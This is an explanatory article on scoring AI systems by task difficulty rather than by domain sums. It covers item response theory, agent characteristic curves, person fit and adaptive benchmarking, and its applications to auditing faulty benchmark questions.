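# Measuring AI Ability by Task Difficulty: Item Response Theory and Agent Characteristic Curves

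## Why score an agent by difficulty instead of adding up domains?

Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence give a system a collection of tasks, record which ones it solves, and try to estimate how capable it is from the results. One way is to average the results within each domain (mathematics, coding, memory and so on) and add up the averages, with some weight on each. Another is to order the tasks by difficulty and find how far up the order the system still succeeds. The difficulty approach draws on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, which psychologists developed to test people. It uses ideas from item response theory, a family of statistical models behind many school and aptitude tests, and from universal psychometrics, a younger field concerned with tests that suit people, animals and machines.

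### The list and the weights

Adding up domains is appealing because most people think of intelligence as something that works on many kinds of problem. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered games toward positions it labelled as wins. Humans can do this across domains, unlike Deep Blue or beavers, which build dams but not beehives. Natural selection also works across domains, but it is less efficient than human engineers because it takes far more time and computation. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the same definition and write of an agent's power to optimize the world "across many domains".

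Adding up an agent's scores across domains requires choosing the domains and a rule for combining the scores. Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed a measure for a single domain, which counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. If one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, the agent scores about 20 bits. But this gives no rule for combining 20 bits in chess with 5 bits in bridge-building. Under a companion post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby pressed him on which set of domains he meant. Presumably he did not mean all of them, since the "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. In the post itself, Yudkowsky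 conceded that a separate problem, how to account for the resources an agent uses, might force him to settle for a partial ordering of intelligences, in which some pairs have no ranking.

Comparing agents domain by domain also gives a partial ordering. If one agent does at least as well as another in every domain, and better in some, it has the higher total under any set of positive weights. If each agent does better than the other in some domain, their ranking depends on the weights.

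Suppose agent A scores 90% in one domain and 30% in another, while agent B scores 50% and 60%. With equal weights, A averages 60% and B averages 55%, so A leads. Now suppose somebody splits the second domain, say "verbal reasoning", into "deduction" and "analogy", and both agents score the same on each half as they did on the whole. A now averages 50% (90, 30 and 30) and B averages 56.7% (50, 60 and 60), so B leads. Neither agent has changed, but the weight on the domain where A is strong has fallen from a half to a third. A leads only if that weight is above three sevenths, or about 43%.

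Giving each half of the split domain half the weight fixes the problem only if people know that the two new domains are halves of an old one, and real collections of tasks don't come labelled like that. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the example of VTAB, a suite of image-recognition tasks in which several tasks use the same input data, so a plain average counts those domains more heavily. Ranking the agents within each domain and averaging the ranks doesn't solve the problem either, because A and B tie before the split, but B wins two of the three domains after it.

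Some researchers have tried to compute weights that ignore duplicates. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) discusses an earlier technique that treats evaluation as a game and weights each task by the probability of playing it in equilibrium. The technique is immune to exact copies of agents, but its weights are discontinuous at exact copies, so two nearly identical elements can receive very different weights. In practice, duplicates are usually inexact.

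The same arithmetic applies to scores that people quote. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets out to measure how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten cognitive domains, weighted at 10% each, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 gets 0 out of 10 points for storing long-term memories and 4 out of 10 for retrieving them. If storage and retrieval were combined into one domain, with a score of 20%, and the resulting nine domains were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 61%.

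Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from test data long before anybody argued about AGI, so it is not arbitrary in the way the A and B example might suggest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a list fixed in advance keeps a system from passing on a favorable subset of domains. The same paper distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from later choices about AI, such as how to weight the domains. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that equal weights do this. A system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage still gets 9 points for its speed, and he asks whether anything that retains nothing between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent.

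One possible answer to Reynolds is to use a different kind of average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes results from the same framework with geometric means, which multiply the scores instead of adding them, so a weak domain lowers the result sharply. A single zero would make the whole result zero, so the method replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5's overall score across the ten domains then falls from 57% to about 15%. If zeros are replaced with one thousandth instead, the score is about 31%. In the two-agent case, the geometric mean puts B ahead by 54.8 to 52.0 even before any splitting. The kind of average is therefore another choice to make, and it can matter more than the weights.

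Commercial indexes change both the domains they include and the weights they give them. In September 2026, version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gave agents 30%, coding 20%, general tasks 30% and scientific reasoning 20%. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0 gives knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks 25% each. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's scores in those four categories as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, for a total of 26.0. With the old weights, and knowledge work standing in for agents, the total is 28.1. That difference of about two points is small, but it is often at least as large as the gap between neighbouring models on such tables.

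### Locating an agent on a scale

*The Benchmark Lottery* notes that averages also have no clear way to account for task difficulty. Psychologists had tools for this early on. José Hernández-Orallo's *From Tasks to Tests* (2017), a chapter on building tests for natural and artificial minds, opens with a distinction Edward Thorndike drew in 1927. The "area" of a performance is the number or share of tasks done correctly, while its "altitude" is the difficulty at which the subject reaches a given success rate. A sum over domains is a kind of area, and the proposed remedy is to report altitude instead.

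Suppose that a test has five levels of difficulty with the same number of tasks at each, and that two agents, C and D, succeed at these rates:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Agent D | 70% | 70% | 70% | 65% | 60% |

Agents C and D both average 67%, so a single total would rank them equally. Yet C is dependable up to level 3 and nearly useless at level 5, while D is mediocre at every level. Hernández-Orallo objects to single numbers because they discard this sort of information. The difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time is level 4 for C and beyond the top of the scale for D. If the evaluator requires 80% success instead, C reaches level 3 and D does not qualify even at level 1. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on the success rate required, so a report of the difficulty an agent can handle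 has to state that rate.

In return, scoring by difficulty gives some stability. If the number of tasks at level 1 doubles, C's average rises to 72.5% while D's barely moves, to 67.5%, so adding easy questions is enough to break their tie. Neither agent's 50% or 80% point changes. But the mix of domains among the tasks at a given level can still shift the success rates there, so this doesn't yet show that the arbitrary weights are gone.

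The hardest task an agent has ever solved is weak evidence of its ability, because a single success can be an accident. Suppose the hardest level consists of twenty multiple-choice questions with four options each, and an agent guesses at all of them. It has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one right, but only about a 1.4% chance of getting at least half right. An agent may also succeed because it has seen the question before, or because the question is easier than its label. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, and can then do things that Einstein can't without being any cleverer than before. A success rate over many tasks of similar difficulty guards against most of these accidents, provided the tasks differ enough that one piece of luck doesn't help with all of them.

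Locating an agent on a difficulty scale is different from giving more points for harder tasks. A points system is still a weighted sum, with difficulty levels in place of domains. If a success earns one point at level 1, two at level 2 and so on up to five, D beats C by 65 to 52 out of 100. If the points double at each level instead (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), D wins by 64 to 38. Somebody has to decide how many easy successes are worth one hard one, and the margin depends on that decision. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of intelligence is also a weighted sum, although it gives larger weights to simpler environments. Finding C's 50% point requires only the tasks in the right order and enough of them at each level, not a decision about how much each level is worth.

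The two methods also treat failures on easy tasks differently. Under a steep points system, D's failures at level 1 barely lower its score. On a difficulty scale, they are a warning sign, because a single position doesn't describe an agent well if it fails 30% of the easiest tasks and solves 60% of the hardest. The tasks may be in the wrong order for that agent.

### The basic terms

An item is a single task or question, graded either as solved or failed, or with a score between 0 and 1. An item's difficulty is its position on a scale, where a higher position means we expect agents to succeed less often. An agent's ability is its estimated position on the same scale, so we can compare an agent with an item directly. In the simplest models, an agent whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

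The results of a test form a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each item. An item characteristic curve uses one column to plot the chance of solving that item against the agents' ability. For a sensible item, the curve rises because abler agents solve it more often. An agent characteristic curve uses one row to plot that agent's success rate against the items' difficulty, and it normally falls. The table's rows for C and D are rough agent characteristic curves, with C's dropping steeply and D's hardly at all. Item response theory provides equations for the item curves and a way to estimate abilities and difficulties together from the grid.

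Difficulty is hard to define because it depends on how the solver searches. Toby, the commenter who asked about domains, gave Yudkowsky two problems. One is to write a program that outputs 10 million bits in which no two neighbours are the same, and the other is to write one that outputs 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 solve the alternating-bits problem, so by the measure of optimization power a solution is worth 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings make a pleasant song, so a solution to that problem is worth fewer bits. Yet the alternating program is easy to write in a few lines, and composing a song is hard. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating problem looks easy only to a mind that sees the short program at once. For a searcher who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes, it is the harder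 of the two.

Both seem to be right, and their disagreement matters for every difficulty scale. The rarity of a task's solutions is different from how hard they are for a particular kind of agent to find. Anyone who ranks tasks by difficulty has to say whether the ranking is based on the results of some group of agents or on some property of the tasks themselves.

### Universal psychometrics

Tests of human ability mostly compare a person with a group. An IQ score, for example, places a person among others of a similar age. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky mocked extending this practice beyond humans by imagining the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon. José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and M. Victoria Hernández-Lloreda developed a research programme from the same concern. Their 2012 report, *Measuring Cognitive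 Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals in a Unified Way*, introduced universal psychometrics as the measurement of cognitive abilities in the "machine kingdom", which includes any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. A journal version, *Universal psychometrics*, appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2014.

The breadth of that kingdom makes testing difficult in practice. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) counts swarms and hybrids among the systems that evaluators increasingly have to deal with, and it is hard to imagine one set of questions that would suit a swarm, a dog and a child. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, had already solved part of the problem. According to The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games*, they devised tests that used no language,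 even in the instructions, and showed subjects what to do through rewards and penalties.

Giving machines a shared interface does not settle what their scores mean. There is no natural population of machines against which to standardize a test, and if an evaluator assembles one, each machine's score depends on which others are in it. This is a large part of why difficulty appeals to the field. Hernández-Orallo (2016) notes that critics have attacked IQ tests for AI as anthropocentric, while item response theory and the analysis of task difficulty have gained ground in AI under the name of universal psychometrics. The founders of universal psychometrics wanted to do more than borrow methods from human testing. Their 2012 report lists difficulty, agent response curves, the cognitive task and the interface among the concepts that the new field should define mathematically. It seeks these definitions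 in algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

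## How does item response theory estimate ability and difficulty?

Item response theory assumes a formula for the chance that a given agent solves a given item, based on the agent's ability and the item's difficulty. The estimates are the abilities and difficulties that make the observed grid of successes and failures most probable. Test developers mostly use three versions of the formula, which differ in how many numbers describe an item.

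### The three formulas

The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Each agent has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, wrote the odds as a product of one number for the person and one for the item's easiness. Taking logarithms turns that product into the difference between ability and difficulty.

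The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which multiplies the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

An agent whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if the task's discrimination is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. High discrimination means a steep item characteristic curve, so a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, set out this model as a convenient substitute for an older one based on the normal (bell) curve. Multiplying the exponent by 1.7 keeps the success rates predicted by the two models within one percentage point of each other.

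The three-parameter model allows for guessing. It adds a floor c, the chance that an agent with very low ability gets the item right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

For a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options, the floor c is about 0.25. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty b then succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between the floor and certainty, instead of 50%. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, consider the floor inappropriate for tasks such as video games, where they expect an agent acting at random to score poorly.

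### From the grid to the estimates

These formulas give the chance of one result. To get the chance of all of an agent's results, we multiply the chances for the separate items. This is valid only under local independence, the assumption that once we know an agent's ability, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Success on different items can still be correlated across a group of agents, and as Rasch pointed out, the correlation will be strong if the agents differ a lot in ability.

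Two questions about the same passage can violate local independence, because an agent that misreads the passage is likely to fail both. A duplicated question violates it completely, and the model then counts one piece of evidence twice. So near-copies, which upset the averages in the domain sums, are still a problem here, because the model assumes that items are locally independent.

If the difficulties are already known, estimating an ability is simple. In the Rasch model, the most probable ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. The harder case is a new test, where the abilities and the item values are both unknown. Birnbaum described a procedure that alternates between them:

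1. Give each agent a provisional ability based on its number of correct answers. An agent that outscores 84% of the others, for example, starts at about 1, because 84% of a standard bell curve lies below that point.
2. Treat these abilities as known, and find the difficulty and discrimination that make each item's column of results most probable. The predicted number of successes on the item then matches the actual number.
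3. Treat the item values as known, and estimate each agent's ability again from its row.
4. Return to the second step, and stop when the estimates have settled.

Birnbaum reports that Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, used a similar procedure on 3,000 people and 90 items, which meant fitting 270,000 responses at once. The method can't give a finite estimate for an agent that solves everything, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. With few items, the alternating procedure also spreads the difficulties too far apart, and testing more agents doesn't fix this. Some later methods avoid the problem by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve. The Rasch model allows another solution, which is to calculate the difficulties without estimating the abilities.

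A grid of results cannot determine where the scale's zero lies, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Researchers have to set the zero by convention, for example by assigning it to a reference item, as Rasch proposed, or to the average ability of the agents tested. The unit also needs a convention, because in the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations changes no prediction. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.

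The other models commonly set one unit equal to one standard deviation of ability in the group tested. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore read an estimated ability of 1.6 as 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average. Ability on this scale is relative to the group, so the same agent gets a lower number if a stronger group takes the test. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, notes that difficulties, too, usually come from earlier results on the same population and not from a theory of the task.

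### Hard items earn no extra credit

The Rasch model does not give difficult items more weight than easy ones when estimating an agent's ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo want evaluators to take difficulty into account, but say that this does not mean difficult problems should count for more. Zhuang and colleagues are less careful, writing that solving a difficult item obviously cannot be equated with solving an easy one.

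In a hypothetical test of five Rasch items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, agent E solves the three easiest and agent F solves the three hardest.

| Item difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of success at ability 0.59 | 93% | 83% | 64% | 40% | 20% | 3.0 expected |

An agent with an ability of 0.59 should solve three of the five items on average, so both E and F get an estimate of 0.59. F's successes on the hard items are evidence of high ability, but it also failed two easy items, and under the Rasch formula the two effects cancel exactly.

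The probability of a row of results is a fraction whose denominator is the same for every row. Its numerator is e raised to the power of (number of successes × θ) minus (sum of the difficulties of the solved items). The second term changes how probable the row is, but it doesn't contain θ, so it doesn't affect which θ makes the row most probable. The solved difficulties add up to −3 for E and +3 for F, so F's pattern is about 400 (e^6) times less likely than E's at any ability. At θ = 0.59, E's pattern has a probability of about 24% and F's about 0.06%.

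The number of correct answers is a sufficient statistic here, meaning that it carries all the information the results contain about ability. Among agents that solve exactly three of the five items, 56% should solve the three easiest and about one in 720 the three hardest, whether the agents are weak or strong. If the model is right, knowing which three items an agent solved therefore adds no information about its ability.

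Difficulty still matters when agents attempt different items. If a third agent solves three out of five items that are each three units harder, its estimated ability is 3.59, which is three units higher than the same score on the easier items would give. When agents take the same test, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their raw scores.

The two-parameter model weights each success by the item's discrimination, and the weighted total replaces the raw score. The weights do not depend on difficulty. Birnbaum gives a deliberately extreme example with two items of discrimination 100 and two of discrimination 1. An agent that solves only one of the items with discrimination 100 scores 100, while an agent that solves only the two items with discrimination 1 scores 2.

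The change can put either E or F ahead. If the two easiest items have a discrimination of 2 and the rest have 1, E's ability is 0.41 and F's is −1.11. If the two hardest items have a discrimination of 2 instead, E's ability is 0.50 and F's is 1.66. So hard items can count for more, but only if they separate agents more sharply. Discriminations are still weights, like those in a domain sum, but the evaluator estimates them from the results rather than choosing them. A different group of agents may produce different estimates.

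Guessing makes the weights also depend on the agent's ability. In the three-parameter model, a success counts for less when the item is far too hard for the agent, because it was probably luck. Birnbaum's formula gives a success on a four-option question with a discrimination of 1 a weight of 0.97 when the agent's ability is two units above the item's difficulty, 0.80 when the two are equal, and 0.35 when ability is two units below. No single total can therefore summarize all the information in the responses, because the weights depend on the ability that the evaluator is trying to estimate.

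If we give all five items a floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, E's estimate falls from 0.59 to 0.30, and F no longer has a finite estimate. The most probable explanation of F's results is that it knows nothing and guessed right three times out of five, so its estimate falls without limit, even though it succeeded on hard items.

### Person fit

E and F have the same Rasch estimate, so a score report that gives only ability hides F's unusual pattern of results. Psychometricians therefore also calculate a person-fit statistic, which compares the agent's pattern of results with the one the model predicts.

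One widely used version takes the gap between each result (1 or 0) and the predicted chance of success, squares it, divides it by the variance predicted by the model, and averages over the items. An agent that behaves as the model predicts should score around 1. E scores about 0.35 and F about 4.9. More than half of F's score comes from its failure on the easiest item, which an agent with an ability of 0.59 should solve 93% of the time.

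A high value is a reason to recheck the agent's results, but it doesn't identify the cause. F may have seen the answers to the hard questions in advance, or failed the easy ones because of something trivial, such as a misread instruction. The items may also be in the wrong order of difficulty for F, as the levels may have been for agent D, in which case no correction to F's score would help. With only five items, the high value could also be due to chance.

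### Item information

An item provides little information about an agent that is almost certain to solve it or almost certain to fail it. In the two-parameter model, item information equals a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the agent's chance of success. It is highest when P is 50% and rises with the square of the discrimination. For a Rasch item, the information is 0.25 for an agent whose ability equals the item's difficulty, 0.10 for an agent two units away and less than 0.05 for one three units away. Guessing lowers these figures. If it gives every agent at least a 25% chance of success, the information for an agent at the item's difficulty falls to 0.15.

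Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The five items give about 0.83 units of information about E's ability, so the standard error is about 1.1. The 95% interval around E's estimate of 0.59 runs from about −1.6 to 2.7, which covers most of the test's range. Cutting the standard error to 0.5 would take at least 16 Rasch items, the number needed if every item's difficulty exactly matched the agent's ability.

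If the evaluator knows roughly how able the agent is, items suited to that level therefore measure its ability more precisely than items with a wide spread of difficulty. *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (Lord, 1952) notes that items of varying difficulty distinguish abilities near any single level less well than equally discriminating items that all suit that level. Adaptive tests apply this principle by choosing each new item based on the results so far. Information measures only precision, so adding items near an agent's level narrows the uncertainty in its ability estimate but does not in itself raise the estimate.

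### Comparisons that do not depend on the items

In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch (1977) traces the idea for his model to 1951, when the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs asked for a study of 125 former pupils who had had serious reading difficulties. Their teachers had tested them over the years with harder texts as they improved, so he could not follow a pupil's progress by counting errors on a single text. In January 1952 he had about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of the texts. He found he could model a child's expected number of misreadings as the product of one factor for the child and one for the text.

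Some years later Rasch explained the model to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who was astonished that the person's factor dropped out when comparing two texts. Frisch's reaction led Rasch to ask which other models had this property, and his model for right and wrong answers is one of them.

The Rasch model lets an evaluator estimate difficulties without estimating abilities. Two items can be compared using only the agents that solved exactly one of them. For each of these agents, the chance that the solved item was the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(b₂ − b₁)), which depends on the two difficulties but not on the agent's ability. If 73 out of 100 such agents solved the first item, we estimate that the second is about one unit harder, whether the agents are weak or strong. Two agents' abilities can be compared in the same way, using only the items that exactly one of them solved.

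In his 1961 paper, Rasch turned the property into a requirement. A comparison of two people should not depend on which items the tester used or who else took the test, and a comparison of two items should not depend on who answered them or which other items were present. He later called this "specific objectivity" because it holds only within a stated frame of reference, which consists of a class of agents, a class of items and the possible outcomes. It is not guaranteed to hold for new kinds of agents.

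Within the frame, the results must fit the model, which requires a single ability, local independence, negligible guessing and the same discrimination for every item. Equal discrimination is the most demanding condition. Suppose one item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and another has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. An agent with an ability of 0 solves the first item 50% of the time and the second 27% of the time. An agent with an ability of 2 solves the first 88% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The curves cross at an ability of 1, so the second item is harder for agents below that ability and easier for agents above it.

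Real tests often seem to break the condition that all items discriminate equally. Birnbaum studied five language tests taken by 3,805 people, estimating each item's discrimination from the correlation between success on the item and the total score. The correlations varied at least five times as much as sampling error would explain. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items, they ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67. He concluded that the items did differ in discrimination, which is a reason to prefer the two-parameter model.

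If the items don't fit, Rasch's followers would change the test rather than the model, much as one would repair a balance that gave a different reading each time. This position is defensible, but discarding items until the rest fit can change what the test covers. The results then depend partly on which items were kept, as a domain sum depends on which domains were chosen. Rasch's comparisons are independent of the items only within a set that someone has already selected for fit. An evaluator who uses a two- or three-parameter model can still compare agents that took different items, as long as shared items or shared agents link the tests, but cannot claim the independence that Rasch had in mind.

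### Are the units equal?

The other dispute is about whether equal distances on the scale represent equal improvements in ability. Suppose one agent improves from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2. Both have multiplied their odds of success on every Rasch item by e. But we could also replace each ability and difficulty x with e^x, which gives Rasch's own product form, with difficulty as the inverse of easiness. The positions 0, 1 and 2 then become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second agent's gain is much larger than the first's, even though every predicted probability stays the same.

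Birnbaum called this an "essentially conventional element" in the relation between ability and results. An evaluator may give one item's characteristic curve any rising shape, and that choice defines the spacing of the scale. The shapes of all the other items' curves are then matters of fact that can be checked against the results. The model as a whole is therefore testable, but a good fit doesn't prove that the spacing is right.

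Whether harder items have higher discriminations than easier ones depends partly on how the evaluator spaces the abilities. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) found that harder items tended to have higher discriminations in all six of his data sets. He removed this correlation by transforming the ability scale.

In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch argued that where results allow specifically objective comparisons, there is a scale on which the agent's and the item's contributions add, and that this scale is unique except for its zero and its unit. He regarded differences along it as interval measurements, like differences in temperature. However, the scale is unique only if we require the contributions to add. Additivity is simple and makes comparisons easy, which is a good reason to prefer this scale, but it isn't evidence that equal distances on the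 scale represent equal differences in ability.

The psychologist Joel Michell objects more fundamentally that psychometricians assume that abilities are quantities when they should test this, and that fitting a Rasch model does not test it. Part of his case is that, oddly, a perfectly precise test would measure less than an imprecise one under this model, because all the model's information about the distances between agents comes from randomness in the results. If every agent above an item's difficulty succeeded and every agent below it failed, the items would order the agents without error but reveal nothing about the distances between them.

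The objection applies to claims about the size of a gain, such as the claim that one system improved twice as much as another, because they depend on the chosen spacing of the scale as well as on the results. Stretching the scale moves agents and items together, so it doesn't change the order of the agents or which items lie at an agent's 50% point.

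## What has item response theory shown about AI test questions?

AI researchers have used item response theory to study benchmark questions as well as the systems that answer them, asking which questions are worth including and which are faulty.

### Early applications

In 2016, Lalor, Wu and Yu applied item response theory to test items for language-processing systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) cites this work as a precedent for comparing people with AI systems. In 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues extended the method to classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, treating each example as an item.

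Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted the two-parameter model to two sets of video game results. One came from about 40 learning programs on 49 Atari games, where a program passed a game if it at least matched a human player's score. The other came from 23 programs entered in a 2015 competition, on 49 games with five levels each. Eight of the Atari games gave no estimates because every program passed *Krull* and failed the other seven, including *Ms. Pac-Man*.

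The estimated abilities ranked the programs almost exactly as their average scores did, so the new information was mostly about the games. Some of the estimates for the games are hard to believe. In the competition data, difficulties reached 84.5, on a scale where abilities normally lie within a few units of zero. One game had a discrimination of 123, so the chance of success rises from 27% to 73% within about 0.02 units of ability. With only 23 programs, a clean split between winners and losers is enough to produce a curve that steep, even for an ordinary game.

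Language model benchmarks contain thousands of questions and are expensive to run. In 2024 Maia Polo and colleagues released tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small selection of its questions, with the same selection given to every model.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

An adaptive test gives different questions to different agents. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the evaluator picks the unused item with the highest information at the current ability estimate, records whether the agent solves it, updates the estimate and repeats. The method assumes a plausible spread of abilities in advance to keep the early estimates finite.

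In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure on language models during training. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the public results of 102 models. The benchmarks included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. They then used these estimates to test six other models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved at different points in training.

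The table compares their method, Fluid Benchmarking, with two methods that choose questions at random. Rank distance is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. Variation is how much a model's score jumps between successive saved versions, relative to its overall gain. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 100 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 100 questions |
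|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring by ability instead of percentage correct. With 100 questions, most of the improvement in variation came from choosing the questions adaptively. Consistent with this, tinyBenchmarks with 100 questions had a rank distance of 9.8, not far behind Fluid Benchmarking, but a variation of 30.5, worse than random questions scored by percentage correct.

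Fluid Benchmarking's advantage in rank distance shrinks as the test gets longer. With 500 questions, its rank distance was 8.3, compared with 9.1 when questions were chosen at random and scored by percentage correct. Rank distance is also only a modest test of validity. Hofmann and colleagues always ranked the models on the second benchmark by accuracy, so the measure shows that the ability estimates predict accuracy on that benchmark well.

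Adaptive testing also lets the evaluator stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, that took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed-length test would have been too long early on or too short later.

Hofmann and colleagues kept a separate ability scale for each of the six benchmarks because a single scale gave worse results. Each model therefore has six ability scores, and combining them into one number requires choosing weights, as in a domain sum.

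The adaptive tests also avoided most faulty questions. Other researchers had already checked MMLU for errors. By their labels, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 faulty ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Faulty questions tend to have low discrimination, so they provide little information and the selection rule rarely picks them.

### Negative discrimination and wrong answer keys

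Discrimination can also be negative, in which case the item characteristic curve slopes downward and more capable agents solve the item less often. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination −1, an agent with ability −1 succeeds 73% of the time and an agent with ability 1 succeeds 27% of the time. Because the two-parameter model weights each success by the item's discrimination, solving such an item lowers an agent's estimated ability.

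A wrong answer key can make more able agents score lower on a question. Suppose a question has four options, the right answer is C, and the key lists B. An agent that knows nothing guesses B a quarter of the time. An agent that knows the answer half the time, and guesses otherwise, picks B 12.5% of the time. An agent that always knows the answer never picks B, so it always scores zero on the question.

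But an item can have negative discrimination even when the answer key is correct. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found it in 4 of the 41 Atari games they could fit the model to, and in 6 of 154 game variants from the competition. One of the four was *Tennis*, where a program has to play quite elaborately to win any points but can avoid heavy losses by never serving. Weaker programs may have passed that way.

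Negative discrimination also reverses the meaning of difficulty. *Tennis* has the highest difficulty of all the Atari games, at 8.22, but its discrimination is −0.13, so by the formula a program with an ability of 0 has about a 74% chance of passing it. An evaluator who sorted the games by difficulty alone would rank a fairly easy game as the hardest.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used downward-sloping curves to search for faulty questions. They collected the answers of 114 models from 2023 to 2026 to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks test science or mathematics, and others ask which of several responses to a prompt is best. The search had three steps:

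1. Remove the 1,822 questions on which the models' answers were tied, invalid or unanimous.
2. Estimate the models' abilities from the questions that broadly agree with the overall ranking of the models, and hold those abilities fixed.
3. Fit two curves to every question, one that rises to certain success for the ablest models and one that falls to certain failure. The question is suspect if the falling curve fits better.

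They keep the discrimination positive and set a fourth item value, the success rate of extremely able agents, to zero. This produces the same kind of downward slope, which fitted better for 874 questions, about 5% of those they analysed. One of these questions was about business etiquette in Japan, and the preferred response in the answer key was that women should take the lead in business meetings.

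Among the 200 most suspect questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. A much simpler method, which counts how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. Flagging questions with low discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter model reached only 72.5%. Disagreement between the key and strong models therefore provides most of the signal, and the more elaborate method adds 3.5 percentage points. These figures leave out questions with no clear best answer. Of all 874 suspect questions, 81% had either a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

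GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged whether an answer key was wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides, since checking some 20,000 questions by hand was impractical. This isn't an independent check, because a question becomes suspect when strong models disagree with its key. When Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4's own answers from the data, the ranking of suspect questions hardly changed, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share.

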